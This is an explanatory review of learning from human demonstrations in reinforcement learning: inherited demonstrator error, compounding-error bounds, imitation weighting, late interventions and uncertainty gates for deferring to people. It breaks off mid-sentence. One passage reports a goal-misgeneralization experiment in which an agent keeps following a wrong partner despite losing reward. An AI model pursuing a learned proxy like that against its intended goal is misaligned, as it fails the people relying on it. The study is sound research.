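# Human demonstrations in reinforcement learning: inherited error and uncertainty gating

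## Learning from reward and learning from people

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Many of these systems, especially robots, also learn from people, who show the machine how to do a task or take over when it goes wrong. The machine can learn those people's mistakes as well.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted. Trial and error alone never succeeded. Copying 200 recorded human attempts succeeded in 12% of trials, and trial and error that also drew on 200 recordings succeeded in 48%. The most successful method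 combined trial and error with 20 to 30 initial recordings and an operator who took the controls during training when the arm got into trouble. After an hour and a half of training, the arm succeeded every time.

The arm needed people, but it ended up doing the job better than they had shown it. After training, it took 4.8 seconds per insertion, while an arm that imitated a comparable amount of human data took 8.3 seconds and succeeded only 29% of the time. Human recordings tend to be clumsy, partly because controlling a robot remotely is awkward. *SpeedTuning* (2026) lists this limit alongside the operators' own shortcomings.

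*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether the robot arm should follow the person or its own estimates of what works depends on the moment in the task. Where people act reliably, copying them works better than relying on a half-trained estimate. Elsewhere, a well-trained estimate can let the robot outperform its operator. The main difficulty is telling which of these situations the robot is in.

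### Reward, policy and value

A situation, or *state*, is the information the learner has at one moment. For the arm, this is its camera images, its position and the forces on its gripper. An action is what the learner does next, here a small movement. The reward is the number it receives in return. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Learners usually care about total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. In the standard notation, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out, the discounted total is

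$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The value of an action in a situation, written Q(s, a), is the average of G if the learner takes that action and then follows its policy. The learner has only an estimate of this number, called a value estimate or Q-value.

Discounting can favour shorter motions even when only success is rewarded. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm a single recording of a plug being inserted into a socket. The recorded motion took 99 steps, more than it needed. They rewarded only success and used a discount factor of 0.97. If the reward for success is 1, the recorded motion has a value of 0.97⁹⁸, or about 0.05, at the first step. The trained arm found a 54-step motion with a value of 0.97⁵³, or about 0.20. A learner that maximises value therefore has a reason to remove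 unnecessary steps.

The learner forms its estimates by repeating a simple correction many thousands of times. After each step, it moves its estimate towards the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the next situation. If no reward arrives and the next situation's estimate is 0.20, the current estimate moves towards 0.97 × 0.20, or 0.194. Each estimate therefore depends on other estimates, many of which are wrong early in training. Liu and colleagues describe arms that kept moving away from the target because of a bad Q-value. Such errors are the reason not to rely on the learner's estimates alone.

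### Why designers want human data

If a learner is rewarded only for success and never succeeds by accident, it has nothing to learn from. This happened to the memory-card arm when it trained alone. One recorded success shows the learner where the reward is.

Exploration on a physical robot can also do damage, because a random movement that is safe in simulation can cause a collision. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) points out that even a harmless failure uses up robot time and someone's attention.

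Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) first tried rewarding a simulated arm for bringing a plug closer to its goal at the bottom of a socket. The arm soon settled against the outside of the socket, where it was close to the goal but couldn't reach it, and never explored the opening. A more careful formula worked but needed delicate tuning. Recorded human demonstrations let them drop the formula and reward only success.

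### Why they do not simply copy

The person whose behaviour the learner receives is the *demonstrator*. (In some experiments a trained policy stands in for the person.) The plainest way to use a demonstrator is behaviour cloning: treat the recordings as a list of situations with the right action beside each, and train a policy to predict the action. For movements, the training procedure typically minimises the average squared gap between the demonstrator's action and the policy's,

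$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \pi(s_j)\rVert^2,$$

where M is the number of recorded pairs. Reward appears nowhere in this formula. If the demonstrator fumbled, the fumble is the right answer. A *demonstrator error*, meaning an action worse for the task's true goal than another available one, counts exactly as much as a good action.

Cloning has a second weakness that would remain even with a perfect demonstrator. The recordings cover only situations the demonstrator encountered. A small error puts the cloned policy in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where its predictions are worse, so the next error is larger. Liu and colleagues cloned 20 recordings of the plug task and got 2 successes in 50 attempts. More recordings do not reliably fix this. When Luo and colleagues cloned human attempts at flipping an object in a pan, 20 recordings gave a success rate of 47% and 200 gave 46%.

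Still, copying is fast. In several of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, an arm that only imitated outperformed the reinforcement learners for the first ten minutes of training. Designers would like to keep that early advantage without the limit that imitation puts on later performance.

### Three ways of combining the two

Human data can serve as a starting point. The designer first clones a policy from the data, then improves it by trial and error. In one variant, residual reinforcement learning, the cloned policy stays in place and the learner works out adjustments to add to it. Luo and colleagues also tried this variant, which succeeded 97% of the time at flipping the object and 0% at inserting the memory card. They
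 think cloned policies are weak at precise work and so give the learner a poor base to build on.

Human data can also stay in use throughout training. Vecerik and colleagues put 100 human attempts per task into the learner's replay buffer, the store of past experience from which it trains, and never deleted them. The learner uses these recordings as evidence of what each action led to, so it can still value another action more highly. On simulated insertion tasks, it usually finished in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrators.

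A stronger version adds an imitation term to the training objective. In Zhao and colleagues' method the policy minimises, up to a scaling factor,

$$-Q(s, \pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s)\rVert^2,$$

where β(s) is a model of what the person would typically do. The weight λ(s) decides who leads. When it is large the policy copies the person, and when it is near zero the policy follows its own value estimate. With the weight fixed at 0.5, their arm improved quickly and then got worse as more clumsy human corrections came in, which is why they let the weight vary from one situation to the next.

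Finally, people can give *live corrections*. An operator watches the robot train and takes control when it heads for trouble, which is called an *intervention*. Corrections cover situations the robot actually gets into, which earlier recordings may miss, but they are not necessarily good actions. Zhao and colleagues had a robot arm hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which was difficult even for the operator. An arm that only imitated the corrections fell to a 40% success rate as poor ones accumulated, while their combined method held at 100% after an hour. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, assumes from the outset that corrections vary in quality.

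### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the learner should rely on people only some of the time, it needs a signal for when to do so. The usual candidate is its own uncertainty, but the term has two meanings.

Santana gives the example of an agent on sandy ground, where an attempt to move away works with probability 0.6. After two attempts, the agent has little idea what that probability is. This *epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data, and a few hundred more attempts would remove most of it. After ten thousand attempts, the agent knows the probability well but still cannot predict whether the next attempt will work, because the remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which more data cannot reduce.

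Human behaviour is partly random. A driver with an obstacle straight ahead and open space on both sides may go left one day and right the next. A learner that treats disagreement among demonstrations as a sign of ignorance will stop there and ask for help every time, and the answers will keep disagreeing. In other tasks, disagreement is informative. Zhao and colleagues compared 20 human attempts at the knot task and found that people acted consistently when picking the knot up and inconsistently where the job needed precision. They took the inconsistency as a warning that people were unreliable at that point. That interpretation seems right for the knot task, but it would be wrong for the driver, who has open space either way.

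### Gates and distribution shift

A *gate* is a rule that determines, case by case, whether an action or a training update comes from human data or the learner's own estimates. The simplest gate compares a measure of uncertainty u(s) with a threshold τ. If u(s) is above τ, the gate is open and the system uses the human source; otherwise it uses the learner's own policy. The human source may be a person on call or a set of recordings. Some gates operate while the system is in use, and others only during training, where they determine whether the learner should imitate a given piece of human data.

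Gates matter most under *distribution shift*, when the situations met in use differ from those met in training. Zhao and colleagues trained an arm to close a bin, then moved the bin just as the gripper approached the lid. The success rate of an arm trained only by imitation fell from 93% to 7%. A gate should detect that such a moment is unfamiliar and hand over control. But its measure of uncertainty usually comes from the same training as the policy, so it too is operating outside its training conditions.

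### Confidence-based autonomy

The idea of asking when unsure goes back at least to a 1996 thesis by Clouse. According to *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), Clouse's learner asked a person what to do whenever its value estimates for all actions were about equal. The fullest early treatment is *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009). Its learner had no reward and trained a classifier on demonstrations. For each new situation, the classifier returned an action and a confidence score. If the score was too low, the learner paused and requested a demonstration.

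Earlier systems had used a threshold set by hand, but Chernova and Veloso computed theirs from the classifier's errors. They tested the classifier on demonstrations it had not trained on and, for each boundary between actions, set the threshold at its average confidence on the ones it got wrong. Because a classifier can be highly confident about a situation far from anything it has seen, the learner also asked for help when the nearest known example was more than three times as far away as the average distance between neighbouring examples.

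The experiment used a simulated highway, where a car travelling at a fixed 60 miles an hour had to weave through slower traffic. The teacher never hit anything.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Test time in contact with another car |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher judged what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner asked, one hand-set threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner asked, computed thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
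| Teacher corrected mistakes afterwards | 547 | 0% |
| Computed thresholds plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

The computed thresholds cut the teacher's work by more than half compared with letting the teacher choose, but collisions remained, mostly when the car merged too close to another vehicle. The learner makes some errors with high confidence, and a gate based only on confidence does not request help with these. To remove them, a person had to see the mistake and supply the right action afterwards. Corrections alone were enough to produce a final policy without collisions, but the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask for help.

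One of the two researchers was the only teacher in these tests, and a good one. The algorithm treated all the teacher's answers as correct and had no reward to check them against, so a worse teacher would have produced a worse driver. Chernova and Veloso acknowledged this limit and left it to future work to build a learner that could improve on its teacher through its own experience.

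## How a demonstrator's mistakes pass into the learner

Demonstrator errors enter most directly when the learner treats every answer as correct, as Chernova and Veloso's did, but training removes some mistakes and amplifies others. A learner can also go badly wrong after demonstrations that contain no mistakes. Much depends on how many demonstrators make the same mistake, whether the learner can recover after going off course, what the demonstrators saw that the learner could not, how long the learner keeps imitating, and when the demonstrators' corrections arrive.

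### Slips and shared habits

Suppose many people demonstrate a decision with one good action and four bad ones. They choose the good action 40% of the time and each bad one 15% of the time. With enough recordings, a cloned policy predicts those percentages. If it samples its actions from those predictions, it chooses the good action 40% of the time, as the people did. If it always takes the action it predicts as most likely, it chooses the good action every time.

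Now suppose the people still choose the good action 40% of the time but all make the same mistake the other 60%. A learner that takes the most likely action now makes that mistake every time, raising the error rate from 60% to 100%. Like a majority vote, this rule removes slips that differ from person to person but reinforces a habit that most people share.

Designers can also use a setting called the temperature, τ, to choose a point between sampling from the predictions and always taking the likeliest action. The policy raises each predicted probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the predictions stay as they are, and near zero the policy almost always takes the likeliest action. At τ = 0.5, the success rate in the example rises from 40% to 64% if the mistakes are scattered, but falls to 31% if people make the same mistake.

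Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a clone can outperform everyone it copies. They assumed unlimited data and k people who contribute equally in every situation. Training a policy to predict their actions then gives the average of their behaviour,

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x),$$

where f_i(y | x) is the probability that person i takes action y in situation x. The clone's average reward is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the reward of the best person. A temperature near zero lets the clone beat that person exactly when the most common action earns more, averaged over situations, than that person does.

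"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Models That Train Them" tests whether a model can play chess better than the players it learned from. Using about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, the researchers trained separate models on players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models were given the moves and results, but no ratings, rewards or picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays the move it rates most likely, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, the models did not outplay the players they learned from, as the paper's theory predicts.

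The improvement came from relatively few positions. Lowering the temperature of the weakest model raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. The lower temperature removed blunders, and Zhang and colleagues note that this is not evidence of chess ideas beyond a human expert's reach.

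The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who slips a lot, but that the same comparison does not hold between 1500 and 2000. If so, the errors left at 1500 would be mostly misunderstandings that the players share. Consistent with this, moves varied less as the rating cap rose, in positions that came up often enough to compare. However, three data sets are limited evidence, and the model may also have been held back by its fairly small size and its lack of a view of the board.

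In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly by inventing a world of fictional people and places and creating 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of its facts right. They then trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When the model drew at random from its predictions, it reproduced the experts' errors about as often as a single expert made them. When it took the most likely answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. The experts' errors were independent by design, but Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share their misconceptions.

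A minority can still outvote a shared misconception if the people who know better say more about it. Suppose 90 people believe something false and 10 know the truth, but each of the 10 writes about it twenty times as often. The data then contain 200 true statements for every 90 false ones. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues give the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

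where r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x and g(a | x) is the share of the data on x that comes from a. On balance, whoever is better at a question must supply more of the data about it. That happens naturally in writing, since lawyers write more about law than other people do. It happens less in robot demonstrations, where an operator usually records the whole task, including the parts they do badly.

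Whether a learner inherits a single demonstrator's mistakes depends on whether they are random or habitual. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low sampling temperature also removes errors that one person makes uniformly at random. But if someone always tilts the gripper slightly to the left, all their recordings agree, and a vote among them cannot reveal the error. A gate that measures disagreement among recordings would assign its lowest uncertainty to the tilt.

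When actions are continuous, behavioral cloning that minimizes mean squared error trains the learner to output the mean of the demonstrated actions in each situation. Averaging cancels errors that fall evenly on both sides of the correct action but keeps any bias the demonstrators share. It can also introduce an error that no demonstrator made. For example, if half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the mean action is to drive straight at it.

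### Small errors that grow

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) briefly calculates how much a clone can lose by drifting away from the recorded situations. The task lasts T steps, and ε is the chance that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator's at any one step. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the clone never recovers from its first wrong action and loses one point on that step and every later one.

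The chance that the first wrong action comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it then costs T−t+1 points. Adding up over all the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon.$$

If each wrong action lost only the point for its own step, the total loss would be Tε. With one wrong action in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that would be 0.1 points, whereas the lost clone loses about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps would double the first loss to 0.2 points and nearly quadruple the clone's loss to 18.8.

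Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result, which two of them had proved earlier. If J is the total expected cost of a policy over the task, π the clone and π* the demonstrator, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

and some tasks really do cost this much. They also proved a gentler bound. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the final cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Imagine the demonstrator performing the whole task, then hand the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on to the end. Each handover costs at most u, and only when the learner would act differently. After T handovers the extra cost is at most uTε. If a person could put things right within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in line with T. If one wrong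 action ruins everything, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns.

In the gentler bound, ε measures disagreement with the demonstrator in the situations the learner itself reaches, and the original recordings give little information about those situations. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. DAgger is an ancestor of the live corrections that robot operators now give.

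Both bounds start from J(π*), the demonstrator's own cost. Even a learner with ε = 0 inherits everything the demonstrator does badly, and DAgger doesn't prevent this because its labels come from the same person. Any loss from compounding errors is added to this inherited cost.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method can avoid T² growth in error, even one that can query the demonstrator while learning. In a situation that never came up in training, their learner has no information about what the demonstrator would do or where any action leads. Giving the learner advance information about where actions lead reduces the growth to T^1.5 or slower.

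Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a much kinder answer under different assumptions. They trained the clone to maximise the probability of the recorded actions. Over a whole recording, this amounts to maximising the probability of the entire sequence, so it limits the chance of leaving the demonstrator's path at any point. If the total reward for the task lies between 0 and R, the loss is then at most of the order of

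$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where n is the number of recordings and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly.

This is consistent with the worst case because Foster and colleagues assume a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, so data from one step helps at all the others. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, their bound becomes quadratic again. When they lengthened a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between cloning and the demonstrator did not grow, after adjusting for the larger total reward.

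Two of their conditions are hard for human data to meet. First, the linear result requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator's behaviour is partly random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step earns reward, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Second, they assume that the learner's set of possible policies includes the demonstrator's own, but no robot policy can reproduce a person exactly.

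*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggests that this mismatch may be a more basic cause of growing errors than a shortage of data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example of how this happens. A model with one adjustable number has to imitate sequences of T zeros and ones. Each digit is usually a fair coin toss, but in one case out of T the whole sequence is ones. Setting the number to 0 reproduces the usual case perfectly and gets only the rare one wrong. Maximum-likelihood training instead pushes the number to 1, which spoils the usual sequences as well, because the penalty in the rare case builds up over all T digits.

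Even with unlimited data, the resulting error exceeds the best available by a factor that grows in proportion to T. Jiang and colleagues found an algorithm that reduces this factor to about √T for the class of models they study. They also proved, under a standard computational assumption, that no fast algorithm restricted to the same models can do better in general. Their sequences are very different from robot arm movements, but the example shows how a demonstrator's unusual habit can cause errors well beyond the occasions when the demonstrator displays it.

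Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions, such as the force and direction of a movement, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is worse than quadratic growth. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. Their argument uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. The demonstrator's corrections stabilise one system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a learner that imitates has to guess how to correct, and in one of the systems its small errors compound. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually outperformed every learned policy.

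The theorem covers simple policies, which give one smooth response to each situation. It need not apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time or draw from a richer distribution of actions, and these did better in the simulation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies committing to several actions at a time, along with more exploratory demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Small slips are therefore useful, because a demonstrator who never strays provides no examples of how to recover.

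All of these guarantees assume that the learner is used in the same environment it was trained in. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that if a new environment leads to situations outside the training data, even unlimited demonstrations can leave performance arbitrarily poor. For example, a car that has copied only dry-road driving has not learned how to turn on ice.

### What the person saw and the learner did not

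Robot policies often act on only the latest one or two camera images, whereas human operators remember what they have just done. If an operator waits three seconds for a liquid to settle before tipping a cup, a recording at 30 images a second contains about 90 nearly identical images paired with "stay still" and one paired with "tip". A policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long it has waited. It tips at a random moment if it samples from its predictions, and never tips if it always takes the most likely action. The low temperature that corrected scattered slips therefore makes the policy stall permanently here, even though the demonstration was correct.

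One common remedy is to have the policy plan a sequence of actions and carry out several before looking again. This is usually thought to work because the policy makes fewer decisions, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that it mainly makes up for missing memory. In four simulated tasks, they compared automated demonstrators that acted only on the current state with others that also used the past. Every policy saw two images, planned 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again.

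When the demonstrator had no memory, policies generally did best by looking again after every action. When it had memory, they benefited from acting for longer without looking. On a furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues also used DAgger-style corrections to reduce compounding errors, but these had much less effect than changing the demonstrator. Once policies had a long enough history, acting without looking no longer helped. They acknowledge that an earlier tool-hanging experiment suggests the opposite, possibly because it used less data. Still, their result is a reason to check what the learner can see before blaming the demonstrator or asking for more recordings.

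Hidden context includes more than memory. For example, a doctor at the bedside notices things that aren't recorded in the chart. Suppose doctors treat only severely ill patients, and that in one hospital 80% of patients with a low reading on some instrument are severely ill. A clone that sees only the reading learns to treat everyone with a low one. In a hospital where the instrument is calibrated differently and only 30% of patients with low readings are severely ill, the clone wrongly treats the other 70%. The doctors made no mistakes, and more records from the original hospital would not correct the clone's rule.

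Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, proved that the bias in such cases can persist however much data the clone receives. It can persist whether the clone uses the noisy measurements or ignores them. They propose a different target. Let s be the part of the situation that the record captures reliably. Instead of asking which action usually accompanies s in the data, their method asks which action the demonstrator would most often choose if s were imposed on the whole population:

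$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(s)=\arg\max_{a}\;P\big(A^{(s)}=a\big),$$

where A^(s) is the action the demonstrator would take with s imposed. A recalibrated instrument leaves this target unchanged. On partly simulated hospital records, their method coped with such shifts better than cloning did. The target is still a compromise, because a policy that cannot see how ill a patient is must give the same treatment to everyone with the same s.

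Context the learner can't see also makes good demonstrators look inconsistent, since a doctor may rightly treat two patients with identical charts differently. A rule that gives less weight to demonstrations wherever they vary, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, would discount the doctor's decisions where they draw most on knowledge missing from the chart.

### Imitation that never fades

If the weight λ on an imitation term never shrinks, part of the demonstrator's error stays for good. A one-dimensional example shows how much. Let a* be the best movement and a_h the demonstrator's, and suppose the value of a movement a falls away from the best as −c(a − a*)². The learner minimises

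$$c\,(a-a^*)^2+\lambda\,(a-a_h)^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a-a^*=\frac{\lambda}{c+\lambda}\,(a_h-a^*).$$

With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the learner keeps a third of the demonstrator's error and a ninth of the lost value, because the loss is proportional to the square of the error. With λ = 9, it keeps 90% of the error and 81% of the loss, which puts it close to human level. More practice does not help, since the calculation already assumes that the learner's value estimates are correct for every movement. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving all the rewards halves c, so the same λ holds the learner closer to the demonstrator.

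The decline that Zhao and colleagues saw with a fixed weight, as clumsy corrections accumulated, is consistent with this account. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize ConRFT, a robot-training method, for what they believe is a greater dependence on the quality of the demonstrations, because it keeps its imitation loss during practice. They make this criticism only in passing, and their own method competes with ConRFT.

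Removing the term is not always enough, because a learner can learn to imitate from reward alone. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for visiting the right next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route after the bot disappeared. The agent received no reward specifically for following, although a side task did train it to predict the partner's position.

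After training, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward. It did far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1. The agent could observe the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop.

The reward was correct throughout. But the partner was never wrong in training, so following it earned the same reward as finding the right order, and the agent had no incentive to learn when to stop following a demonstrator. One suggested fix is to train with a wider range of partners, including bad ones. The experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is, because the partner was a program and people are rarely wrong so consistently.

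### Corrections that come late

An operator watching a robot has to decide when to step in as well as what to do. To measure how consistent that timing is, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of the robot policy π₀ failing on 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second at 30 frames a second). One operator's timing varied much more than the other's, with 39% of that person's interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

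The two people in the study watched recordings, without controlling a robot or risking damage to one. Every video showed a failure, so the study cannot show how often an operator would step in needlessly or miss a problem. It does show that the same person picks different moments to step in when watching the same events again.

The effect of a late intervention depends on how the learner uses it. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the robot gets +10 for success and −1 on the step just before an intervention. Suppose it makes a bad move at step 50 and the operator takes over at step 80. The penalty falls on step 79, when the robot may have been doing nothing wrong. With a discount factor of 0.97, the bad move receives a penalty of 0.97²⁹, or about 0.41, while the move at step 79 receives the full penalty. If the operator intervenes on only half of such occasions, a single value estimate settles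 at the average of the two outcomes, which describes neither. Their method therefore estimates the full distribution of outcomes.

Imitating the corrections has a related problem. If the human takes over only after the robot has got into a bad situation, the corrections show how to recover from it but not how to avoid it. The bad moves that led there go uncorrected, and a learner that treats uncorrected moves as approved will count them as good.

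Some designers ask for advice earlier, before the person is sure of it. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, argue that early, uncertain advice may sometimes be more useful than late, certain advice. They tested the effect of uncertainty on a 12-by-12 grid where a fifth of the tiles were holes and reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Before training, an advisor rated some tiles from −2 to +2, and an uncertainty u between 0 and 1 set how strongly the ratings changed the learner's starting policy.

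To turn the ratings into probabilities, the method gives each piece of advice a belief b that a tile is good, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. The probability is b + u/4, because there are four possible moves. The top rating for the goal gives a probability of 1 when u = 0, 0.625 when u = 0.5, and 0.4 when u = 0.8. As u grows, the probability approaches 0.25, the same as a random choice. The method then combines the advice with the learner's own policy.

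One advisor was a program with full information, which rated either every tile or only the holes and the goal. The other was one of the researchers, who also knew the map and rated 10% or 5% of the tiles. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 attempts, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, the learner collected a total reward of 698.

| Uncertainty u | Program, all tiles | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% of tiles | Person, 5% of tiles |
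|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Only one setting, the program that rated just the holes and the goal at u = 0.8, fell below 698. This is weak evidence of harm, because Dagenais and David found no statistically significant difference between advised and unadvised learners once u reached 0.6. But with ratings for only 5% of the tiles and no uncertainty, the learner collected more than eleven times as much as it did alone.

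The columns show good advice losing its influence, because the researchers set u themselves and never made the ratings wrong. They don't show the effect of bad advice given with confidence. Under the researchers' formula, an advisor who was completely certain that the goal was a hole would set the starting probability of stepping onto it to zero.

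## When handing a decision to the human reduces error

A gate does not make the learner or the human more accurate. It only settles which of them answers. The system's total error is therefore the human's error on the cases the gate sends over plus the learner's error on the cases it keeps. Let e_H(x) and e_L(x) be the chances that the human and the learner get situation x wrong, and let g(x) be 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. Averaged over situations, the system's error rate is

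$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,e_H(x)+(1-g(x))\,e_L(x)\big].$$

Subtracting the learner's own error rate leaves the change that the gate makes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(e_H(x)-e_L(x))\big].$$

Handing decisions to the human reduces error only if the human makes fewer errors than the learner on the cases the gate hands over. The human's average error over all cases is not part of this condition.

### A worked example

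Suppose a system faces 1,000 decisions, of which 900 resemble its training data and 100 do not.

| Cases | Learner's errors | Human's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar | 18 (2%) | 36 (4%) |
| 100 unfamiliar | 32 (32%) | 10 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 46 |

With a perfect gate, which sends exactly the unfamiliar cases to the human, the learner makes 18 errors and the human makes 10, for a total of 28. A more realistic gate might send 60% of the unfamiliar cases to the human, along with 5% of the familiar ones by mistake. The human then makes 6 errors on 60 unfamiliar cases and 1.8 on 45 familiar ones, while the learner makes 12.8 and 17.1 on the rest, for a total of about 38.

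Handing an unfamiliar case to the human prevents 0.22 errors on average, while handing over a familiar one adds 0.02. Failing to hand over an unfamiliar case therefore causes eleven times as many extra errors as handing over a familiar one. Handing over familiar cases mainly wastes the human's time, since they make up 45 of the 105 questions.

If the human instead errs on 40% of the unfamiliar cases, the perfect gate leads to 18 + 40 = 58 errors, and the gate that misses 40% of the unfamiliar cases leads to about 56. Both are worse than having no gate.

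The human's average error rate can be a misleading guide to whether handing over decisions will reduce errors. Someone who errs on 10% of all cases would make 100 errors alone, compared with the learner's 50, yet the perfect gate would reduce the total to 28. Someone who errs on 0.5% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones would make about 45 errors alone, but the same gate would raise the total from the learner's 50 to 58.

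### Errors that depend on the gate

This arithmetic assumes that errors within each group do not depend on whether the gate opens, but a gate may pick out the cases that people also find hard. If all ten of the human's errors on unfamiliar cases fall among the 60 the realistic gate catches, and the learner's errors stay evenly spread, the total rises from about 38 to 42. People may also behave differently once they know a machine has passed them a case.

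In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested a system that looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and passed about 1% of the images to people. Based on labels volunteers had supplied earlier, individual people were right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%, so combining them looked promising. They then showed 198 recruits a selection of the deferred images, half of which the model had got wrong. Without any message about the model, the recruits were right 58.4% of the time.

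The recruits were not the original volunteers, so harder images may not explain the whole drop. But their errors clearly overlapped with the model's. They were right on 66.3% of the images that the model had classified correctly and on 50.5% of the others, which is no better than chance. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images the system deferred. At the recruits' rates, people would get about 60% of those right, so deferring to them would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points.

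Telling the recruits that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they concentrated harder. A similar message had a worse effect in a medical study. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients who were short of breath and could have any combination of three conditions. The system showed its predictions for some conditions and, where it was probably wrong, displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

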